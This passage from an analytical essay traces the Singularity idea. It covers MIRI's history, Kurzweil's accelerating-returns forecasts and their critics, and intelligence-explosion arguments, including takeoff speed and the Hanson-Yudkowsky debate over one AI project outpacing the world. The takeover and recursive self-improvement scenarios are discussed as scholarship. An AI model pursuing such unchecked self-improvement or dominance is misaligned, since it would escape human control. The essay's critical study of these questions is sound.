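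On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit and would expand it. The Singularity Institute was glad to give it up. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its executive director told supporters that for twelve years the organisation had mostly worked on "movement-building", through the Summit, the website Less Wrong and other programmes. He said this had produced a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. He thought the institute had done this work well enough, and it would now turn to research. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over teaching people to reason better.

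MIRI (2013) explained that the buyer and seller had also agreed to change the institute's name, so that the public would not confuse the Singularity Institute with Singularity University. The staff chose the present name after some market research. The organisation that had done most to promote the Singularity as a cause thus gave up the word as part of a business deal, although Yudkowsky had been complaining about its connotations for years.

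Research needed different funders. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and smaller sums from two funds with similar aims. By 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they prioritised policy and persuading the public over the research its director had intended. The institute had returned to movement-building, this time to stop the development of the smarter-than-human AI it had set out to create in 2000. In 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

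Thiel, who had once funded Yudkowsky's work, later came to oppose him. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* cites recordings of a private lecture in September 2025 in which Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

### The word in the AI companies

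The heads of the largest AI companies now use the word "singularity" in public with little embarrassment. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman declared that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, and argued that the change would feel manageable to the people living through it. In June 2026 Hassabis, by then the head of Google DeepMind, spoke at Stanford's business school, whose futurist club had co-sponsored Hofstadter's symposium. He predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

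Both men have documented ties to the movement, Hassabis through the Summit and his first investor, and Altman by his own account of Yudkowsky's influence. Their use of the word "singularity" is much weaker evidence, because by 2025 it had been in bestsellers, films and the name of a university, and a person could pick it up without having heard any of the arguments. Altman's "event horizon" and "takeoff" are more specific, since speakers on the Singularity used both terms in the 2000s. But he uses "event horizon" differently from Vinge, saying in his first sentence that we are past it and then describing what the 2030s will be like. Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is closer to Kurzweil's sense of "singularity" than to Vinge's.

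## Why did Kurzweil expect machines to match people within a generation?

Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy as much computing power as a human brain by about 2020, and machines to equal people fully by 2029. He derived both dates from the law of accelerating returns, his theory that evolutionary processes, of which technology is the latest, progress exponentially. Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Kurzweil (2005) presented it in a 23-minute TED talk, *The accelerating power of technology*. That November, Kurzweil (2005) gave a longer talk, *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, at the Council on Foreign Relations and took questions.

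### From evolution to the price of computing

Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the capabilities created in one stage to produce the next. DNA, and RNA before it, took billions of years to evolve. Once organisms could store information in DNA, animal body plans appeared in about ten million years, in the Cambrian explosion. Homo sapiens evolved in a few hundred thousand years, and the first technologies, such as stone tools and fire, took tens of thousands. People then used each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pen and paper, but by 2005 they could design a new one in weeks because software did much of the design work.

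A member of the Council asked what force could keep all this on a straight line. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process is "a reverse entropy function". He said that not every step adds complexity, and simple one-celled creatures still exist, but the most complex organisms have become steadily more complex. His answer gives a reason for evolution to speed up, but not for it to do so regularly enough to forecast from.

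Kurzweil turned to computers for evidence that technological progress was regular. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy on 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. The curve spans five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law covers only integrated circuits. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes and keep the vacuum, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to replace flat ones in the same way.

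The curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because the doublings came faster over time. Price-performance took about three years to double in 1900, two years in the middle of the century and one year by 2005. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate also grows.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, derives the growth of computing power from a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a given sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both knowledge and power grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, growth becomes double exponential.

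The derivation is correct, but it assumes that new ideas do not get harder to find, which critics dispute. If the easy ideas come first, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to only the square root of computing power, then W increases only as the square of time. Kurzweil considers faster cases, in which W becomes infinite on a definite date, and rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite, but he does not consider slower ones.

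Kurzweil also answered critics who said that nobody can predict technology. He agreed that he could not predict Google's share price in three years or the next wireless standard, but he thought the combined result of countless engineering projects, recessions and bankruptcies was predictable. He compared it to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very accurately even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

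The comparison has a weakness, because chip companies, unlike molecules, can read forecasts and act on them. Kurzweil told the Council that the semiconductor industry had a roadmap and had followed it closely for 25 years, and his 2001 essay quotes an IBM scientist who suspected that Moore's Law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". A smooth curve may therefore show only that firms can keep to a shared timetable while the engineering allows it. No such timetable existed in the first half of the century, so this explanation does not account for the machines of that period, which are the best evidence Kurzweil had.

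### How much computing is a brain?

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into a date. He based his dates on 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or ten thousand trillion, which he estimated would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10¹⁹ for a closer copy, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction.

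In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the transcript of a panel, the critic Edward Rothstein suggests that the brain may be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replies that a thousandfold error would delay the date he predicted by nine years, and a billionfold error by only 26.

His forecast is much more sensitive to the growth rate. According to the formula in his appendix, a thousand dollars bought about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2005, so 10¹⁶ was nearly 18 doublings away. At one doubling a year, a thousand dollars would buy that much in 2023, the date in the appendix (he gave the Council 2020). The date moves to about 2040 if each doubling takes two years, and to about 2049 if it takes two and a half.

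Kurzweil accepted that machines would need the right software as well as fast hardware, and proposed copying the software from the brain. He said that brain scanners' resolution was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled about 15 of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to model the rest by the 2020s. Hofstadter had wondered whether human brains might be too simple to understand themselves. Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must fit in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes and compresses to between 30 and 100 million, less than Microsoft Word. Experience then makes the brain far more complicated than its design.

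His best example was the cerebellum, which forms skills such as catching a ball and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He told the Council that a simulation of it worked quite well. When he gave the same argument to artificial intelligence researchers the following year, Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, reported that the simulation had a little over 10,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count of the brain's neurons, that is about one neuron for every five million in a real cerebellum. Many researchers and philosophers doubted that better scans would lead to the software at all.

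Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. In 1989 scientists had sequenced only a ten-thousandth of a genome, and critics said the whole genome would take centuries. The amount of sequenced data then doubled every year. Ten years into the project researchers had finished only 2 per cent, but Kurzweil pointed out that seven doublings turn 1 per cent into more than 100, and the project finished on time. The arithmetic works, since a little over 13 doublings turn a ten-thousandth into the whole.

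The genome project makes Kurzweil's case for machine intelligence look stronger than it is. The biologists knew how long the genome was and had a method that worked, so they could measure how much closer each doubling brought them to finishing. Nobody in 2005 knew how much brain data would be enough to build a machine that matched people.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil told the Council that the 20th century had achieved only 20 years of overall progress at today's rate, and that the 21st would achieve 20,000. In 2001 he had estimated 25 years for the 20th century. *Reinventing humanity*, his article from the same period, makes clear that "today's rate" means the rate in 2000, and that he took the rate to double every decade.

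Both figures follow if you count each decade at the rate it reaches in its last year. The 1990s then contribute 10 years of progress, the 1980s 5, the 1970s 2.5, and so on back to 1900, for a total of just under 20. The first decade of the new century contributes 20, the second 40 and the last 10,240, for a total of 20,460. This method overstates progress in both centuries by nearly 40 per cent, because the rate is lower for most of each decade than at the end. If the rate rises continuously, the 20th century comes to (10/ln 2)(1 − 2⁻¹⁰), or about 14 years, and the 21st to (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1), or about 15,000. With either method, the 21st century has about a thousand times as much progress as the 20th.

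Kurzweil added that the world would make its next 20 years of progress in 14 years, and the 20 after that in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix on his website, that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". He would be right if each interval were half the one before, because 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's objection therefore shows only that Kurzweil's wording was loose.

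Another of the numbers is wrong. At TED, Kurzweil said that by 2029 information technology would be 2²⁵ times better for the price, "millions of times more powerful". That is right for 25 yearly doublings, which multiply power by about 34 million. By November the figure had become "a factor of a billion in 25 years". A billion takes almost 30 doublings, so power would have to double about every ten months. His assumption that the growth rate rises doesn't explain the difference, because the formula in his appendix gives a factor of only about 58 million between 2005 and 2030. At his rates the error amounts to about four years, so it changes his dates little, but listeners had no way to notice it.

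At the Council, a woman from the bank Lehman Brothers asked Kurzweil whether poor people getting a technology ten years after rich people would matter much more once progress became very fast. Kurzweil agreed about the delay but said it would fall to five years within a decade and to two or three within two decades. He gave the example of AIDS drugs, whose price had fallen from $20,000 per patient per year to about $100 in poor countries. But by his own measure, the gap would stay the same size, because being five years behind when progress is twice as fast means missing as much of it as being ten years behind did before.

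### Who chose the milestones?

Kurzweil's most ambitious chart runs from the origin of life to the computer. It plots how long ago each great event happened against the time until the next one, and on logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. He told both audiences that some people had accused him of picking events to fit, so he had used lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, none of whom was trying to make his point. He gave the number of lists as 15 at TED and 14 at the Council. Their events formed the same line, only a little thicker.

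Theodore Modis, the physicist and professional growth forecaster who had collected the lists, was not impressed. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that all the data came from two of his own articles. He had tried to find independent sources but had not entirely succeeded. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer gave him a list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both relied heavily on the other twelve, one of which a biology professor had posted online as a class assignment. Kurzweil then reached 15 by adding Modis's average of 13 of the lists as if it were another source.

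That leaves 12 independent lists, and only Sagan's gives dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the present. Twelve lists are enough to show that Kurzweil didn't invent the pattern, but the people who drew them up may all share the same bias. Modis (2012) raises this objection to his own data in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. A woman had told him he should have included Facebook, which she thought was just as important as the internet. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and he thinks this alone could explain why the milestones seem to crowd together.

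The design of the chart makes the problem worse. The wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present. After an event a million years ago, the wait may be anything up to a million years, but after one a century ago it is a century at most. Anyone who made such a chart, in any period, would therefore tend to find history speeding up towards their own lifetime. The *Washington Monthly* (2005) also complained that the chart stops about thirty years before the present. The acceleration ought to be easiest to see in those years.

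Kurzweil's choice of technologies drew the same suspicion. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a broadly sympathetic piece on LessWrong, says that plenty of technologies have broken his law and that he does not mention them. A commenter fairly replied that this is of little use without examples. Eric Drexler, the pioneer of molecular nanotechnology and generally an ally of Kurzweil, came closer to giving some. He suggested tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation, and said that some had followed exponential trends and some had not.

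### Rabbits in Australia

Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in technology could continue because the approaching end of one technology creates pressure to find a successor. He was answering an objection he often heard and raised himself, that exponential growth in nature usually ends, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they have eaten the vegetation. He accepted that physical limits exist but thought they were a long way off. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be 100 million times more powerful than a human brain.

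The historical evidence for this reply is four transitions between five technologies, which is a respectable record but a small sample. Pressure to find a successor also does not guarantee that one will arrive on time, which matters for a forecast with dates.

Modis thinks the whole approach rests on the wrong curve. Natural growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve: X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the curve looks just like an exponential. A series of technologies may form a chain of small S-curves, as Kurzweil said, but in Modis's view the chain itself follows a larger S-curve that also levels off. Kurzweil agreed that his trends would eventually level off, but only long after the Singularity.

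Modis therefore tried to estimate how far away the ceiling was. Kurzweil often said that technology had reached the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. He suggested defining the knee as the point where people start to notice the growth, and looked for it in the histories of world population, American oil production and Moore's Law. In these cases, the knee came at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling, so he concluded that a trend at its knee can grow less than a hundredfold more. On Kurzweil's chart, supercomputers reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. By Modis's reasoning, they could then never reach 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

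This part of the critique is much weaker than the rest, because Modis bases a forecast on the position of the knee after showing that it has no definite position. He gets 28 per cent when he dates the start of the population explosion to 1950, but 8 per cent when he dates it to the 17th century. He is surely right that the growth has a ceiling, but his method cannot show where it is.

Modis also made a forecast that people could check. He fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to 28 milestones in the history of the universe. The exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. With twenty more years of data, Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones predicted for 2009, 2015 and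 2018 appeared, and he takes this as confirmation that there will be no Singularity.

Modis's result is evidence against the runaway curve. But that curve is far steeper than a rate that doubles every decade, and it reaches infinity on a particular date, which Kurzweil had ruled out. The result also depends on Modis's judgement of what qualifies as a milestone. He thinks the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and a reader in 2026 could reasonably say that the AI part has already arrived.

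### Has anything outside computing sped up?

At the Singularity Summit in 2007, Peter Norvig of Google asked why the world's economy was not accelerating if progress was. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports him saying that global output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. Life expectancy showed no acceleration either. The 1.6 per cent must refer to output per person, since the population alone grew by about 1.3 per cent a year.

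Norvig's figure is consistent with exponential growth, since growth at a steady percentage is exponential, but it conflicts with the bolder claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. At 1.6 per cent a year, output per person doubles in about 44 years and rises about fivefold in a century, whereas Kurzweil promised his audiences a century with a thousand times as much progress as the last.

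Kurzweil replied that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a vastly better iMac cost $1,149. Statistics do miss such improvements, but much more for computers than for food or housing. He also replied that his projections of acceleration generally referred to information technology. That is a large concession, because it generally limits his promise of 20,000 years of progress to computing.

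Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covered only information technology, but he thought information technology was absorbing everything else. In his view, biology was becoming a matter of reprogramming genes, and information technology would make up most of the economy by the 2020s. A man at the Council had asked him about the internal combustion engine, which still powered cars although fuel cells had been around for a long time. Kurzweil admitted that old-fashioned industrial technology still dominated energy, but he said nanotechnology would fix this within 20 years by making solar panels cheap and efficient. On this view, the law applies to an industry only once it has turned into an information technology, and none of his charts shows when that will happen.

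Norvig's second test, according to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blog post by someone who heard the talk, was to search Google Scholar for papers containing both "AI" and "unlike previous". He found that researchers had been claiming breakthroughs at about the same rate since 1968, and inferred that the field was not on the verge of anything major. The test was a clever way to measure claims of breakthroughs but a poor way to predict a real one, since neural networks began to advance rapidly about five years later.

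Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, went further than Norvig and argued that innovation had been slowing down for more than a century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. He calculated that humanity had already reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology, and that by 2024 innovation per person would fall below its highest rate in the Dark Ages. American patents per head also fell after peaking in 1916, although Reason (2005) noted that by 1999 they had recovered to 75 per cent of their highest level.

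Kurzweil dismissed this in The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), saying that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and no basis for measuring innovation. This is an odd complaint, because Kurzweil's own grandest chart was made from such lists. Huebner's paper supports a better reply, since it acknowledges that there were more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th, though the population grew faster. Huebner's data therefore suggest that each innovation took more people, which is a real problem for Kurzweil's assumption that ideas do not get harder to find. They do not show that technology was coming to a halt, and Huebner's forecast for 2024 now looks absurd.

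Steady growth over the past century does not prove that growth will stay steady. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of eras separated by sudden, drastic increases in the growth rate, and thinks intelligent machines could bring the next one. If he is right, neither the past century's steady growth nor a smooth curve like Kurzweil's is much help in predicting when that increase will come.

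*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that an economist in ancient Egypt, medieval Burgundy or Victorian England who extended the economic growth trend of the time would have predicted that growth would reach infinity in the early 21st century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration in growth or to the recent stagnation.

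Nordhaus (2017) argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the crucial question is how easily information can replace other inputs to production. If it cannot replace them easily, the slow parts of the economy hold back the fast ones, however cheap computing becomes. Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that today's arguments about artificial general intelligence are still mostly about how to interpret the history of technology, and only secondarily about the machines.

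### Computing since the talks

The computing speed that a dollar buys, on which Kurzweil's hardware date most depends, has grown more slowly than he expected. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that the number of calculations per second per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows a thousandfold in 25 years, compared with 34 million-fold if it doubled every year. Chips built for AI have done better by using less precise arithmetic, but engineers can reduce the precision only so far.

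The total computing used to train the leading AI models has grown much faster than Kurzweil's curve. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán, also at Epoch AI, found that it increased four- to fivefold every year between 2010 and 2024, doubling every five or six months. Computing per dollar improved by only about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for a small part of that growth. Companies achieved most of the rest by buying many more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil had allowed for something like this, since he expected people to put more resources into a technology as it became more effective. But he told his audiences about a computer that anyone could buy for a thousand dollars, whereas the AI companies spent billions on computing power.

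## Why would machines smarter than people go on to make smarter ones still?

Kurzweil used his curves to predict when machines would become as capable as people, but the curves give no reason to expect sudden change afterwards. Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute relied instead on Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a chain of ever more intelligent ones. This argument doesn't depend on the curves, but it assumes that the chain would keep going, and the short talks did not defend that assumption.

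### Closing the loop

In the five-minute introduction he wrote in 2007, Yudkowsky said that intelligence is the source of technology, so using technology to improve intelligence "closes the loop". He gave the example of people who become much smarter by connecting their brains to computers. They would probably use their new intelligence to design a better connection, and the people who used that one would do an even better job on the third. The purest case would be an artificial intelligence rewriting its own source code. The argument has four premises:

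1. Intelligence produces technology.
2. Technology can improve intelligence, in a brain or in a machine.
3. An improved mind is better at designing the next improvement.
4. The gains do not run out until intelligence is far beyond the human level.

Yudkowsky defended the first premise by comparing people with chimpanzees. He asked his listeners to forget about college professors and book learning, and said that social skills "reside in the brain, not the kidneys". That is hard to dispute, but people had much the same brains ten thousand years ago, when they had no writing, so much technology must also come from knowledge they accumulate and share.

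He supported the fourth premise with little more than an analogy. He said that improving intelligence even slightly makes the process accelerate, like a pen balanced on one end that falls as soon as it tilts. The analogy leaves out the possibility that a mind trying to improve itself might find each step harder than the last.

*The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's talk at the Stanford summit the year before, in which he described an AI that redesigns itself to become smarter and then uses its greater intelligence to do it again. He also said that all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence that starts with the simplest animals, and that his audience was wrong to picture a scale running only from dull humans to clever ones. If he was right, a machine climbing the scale at a steady pace would spend little time at the human level before it passed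 the cleverest person.

### When do the gains run out?

Two simple calculations, which the speakers did not use as models in these talks, illustrate why the fourth premise is decisive.

Suppose a machine takes two years to design its successor, which works twice as fast and so needs one year to design the next. The machine after that needs six months, the one after it three months, and so on. The design times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many redesigns fit into four years. Chalmers traces this reasoning to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky.

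Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 50 per cent more capable, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on, with each gain half the one before. The machine's capability (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125 × …) never passes about 2.4 times the starting level, however many redesigns follow.

A machine could redesign itself infinitely many times within four years and end up only 2.4 times as capable as it began, if its gains kept shrinking. Showing that machines would redesign themselves faster and faster therefore does not show that they would become vastly more intelligent. For this reason, Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. In his example, each machine is twice as fast as its designer and 10 per cent more intelligent. With the gain held at 10 per cent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years if physics allowed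 it.

A single equation covers many of the cases in between:

dI/dt = aI^k

Here I is the machine's capability, a is a positive constant that sets the pace, and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. The table starts with I = 1 and growth of 10 per cent a year.

| k | After 2 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | Time needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
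| ½ | 1.21 | 2.10 | 4.0 | Longer than the one before |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.46 | 7.4 | Always about 7 years |
| 2 | 1.25 | 10 | Infinite since year 10 | Half as long as the one before |

When k is below 1, the machine's percentage gain falls each year, though its absolute gain still rises if k is above 0. When k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as on Kurzweil's charts. When k is above 1, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date; in reality, growth would continue until it met some limit the equation leaves out. The three cases look almost the same for the first two years, so an observer could learn little from early data about which one was under way.

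A value of k = 2 arises naturally if machines do the research and each year of their work makes them faster by a fixed percentage. Faster machines also fit more working years into each calendar year, and the two effects multiply. k would be below 1 if the growing difficulty of finding good ideas used up most of the extra ability. The equation has no ceiling for any value of k, however, so it cannot describe a machine that stops improving at 2.4 times its starting level.

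At the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge (2005) described a hypothetical law that would prevent the Singularity, under which even the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only slow, steady progress. Large software projects would fail, and programmers in the far future would be digging through old code "thousands of years deep". Demand for faster chips would fall behind Moore's Law, and software would not be good enough to help engineers design radically new hardware.

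Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls much the same outcome an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers could build millions of machines as clever as John von Neumann and get only slightly more work out of them than out of one. His main evidence against it is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more effort. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". It is fair evidence that no barrier stopped intelligence from increasing between ape and human, but it is weak evidence about increases beyond the human level.

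The same paper has a much better analogy than the pen, the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A difference of well under one per cent separated a safe experiment from a disaster, and Fermi knew the limit because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds well enough to make that kind of calculation.

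### A philosopher's version

Chalmers restates the argument in steps, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timeline is much looser than the one the Singularitarians promised.

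Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion true whatever happened.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that Chalmers's argument requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming looks extendible, since programmers can apparently improve any software. Having children is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce smarter babies.

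Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis to get from AI+ (machines smarter than humans) to AI++ (machines far smarter than humans). It holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. A machine whose gains halve with each redesign breaks this rule every time. Chalmers made a previously unspoken assumption explicit, which was useful but did not establish that the assumption was true.

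The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He divides the hypothesis into three claims: the general intelligence of artificial agents is a quantity, its growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will cause a break in human history. He argues that the assumptions about growth lack support because good ideas get harder to find, research has bottlenecks that more intelligence does not remove, and physical resources are limited. His division is also useful to people who disagree with him, since someone can accept the acceleration and still doubt that it will cause a break.

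### Hours or years?

Vinge's 2005 talk gives the period's clearest account of how long the transition might last. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil and Moravec on the soft side and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" on the hard side.

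Vinge considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very hard to be optimistic about one. It would begin like an avalanche, and people probably could not plan for it. He suggested that it might start as a side effect of some innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or at the climax of an arms race. Jon Udell, a technology writer who spoke at the same Acceleration Studies Foundation conference, reported that everyone there agreed that they wanted a soft takeoff. He also recorded Vinge's comparison of people after the Singularity to goldfish today. You could explain the present day to Mark Twain in an afternoon and he would enjoy it, but you could not explain any of it to a goldfish.

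Vinge favoured intelligence amplification as a way to make a soft takeoff more likely. It might let researchers keep up with events, even if it did not slow those events down. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, which a machine designed from scratch could do without. Vinge accepted the point. He proposed encouraging public research, so that the work would not be left to secret military projects, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

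Kurzweil argued for a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky's announcement of the 2006 summit listed that question and how humans would stay in control as his topics. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he accepts the logic of the feedback loop but disputes the timing. He suggests that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far, even if they could think faster and remember more. Machines that reached the human level would therefore not immediately begin runaway self-improvement. Kurzweil expected machines to match people in 2029 and dated the Singularity to 2045, which leaves sixteen years for people to adapt and merge with the machines.

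The shopping mall example shows that an average human mind is not enough to start an intelligence explosion. The example is less reassuring when applied to AI laboratories, because they would want a machine as good as their best researcher rather than an average person, and could then run thousands of copies of it.

The line between soft and hard takeoffs is also less sharp than the names suggest. Suppose the machine whose redesigns each take half as long as the one before also doubles its capability each time. The first eight redesigns take all but six days of the four years and make it 256 times as capable, and all the others happen in those six days. An observer would see a soft takeoff for almost four years and then a hard one. Anna Salamon, who presented the institute's case at the 2009 summit, claimed only that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden", which is about as much as the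 argument supports.

### Could one project pull ahead of the world?

If the gains came quickly enough, the first project to start the loop might leave everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts that began in November 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

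Hanson invited his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its best improvements secret and plans to continue until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think and build better computer tools. His team built a working system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart was right about almost everything, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones,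 and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

This is a strong objection, because Engelbart had technology that made people better at designing technology, and the gains still ran out. Hanson also said that a winner's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins make later ones easier, and shrinks when competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. Farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest innovations in the history of life, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information now leaked more easily.

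Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams with good tools would.

Yudkowsky answered this more fully in his 2013 paper. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic methods. Engelbart's engineers had better tools, but their brains were unchanged. An AI could use its gains to improve all of these, so on this view, past economic growth lacked the most important part of the feedback loop. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's position. It shows that an AI would have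 options that Engelbart's team lacked, but not how much it would gain from using them.

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky described "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights of its own. He guessed that the field needed about ten more insights of the largest kind. He also argued that intelligence does not simply add up, because a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human.

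Speed would give such a machine another advantage. Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds. He said it would experience as many years as have passed since Socrates in about eight hours, but the correct figure is about 21 hours.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's position depended on intelligence being divisible into many small parts, each developed in a different place. Each project would then do only a fraction of the world's thinking, and none could "go critical" alone. He believed instead that the brain had a few major systems, just as the body has one heart rather than a hundred small ones. He also said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. This would help one project get ahead, but it couldn't work if every project did the same.

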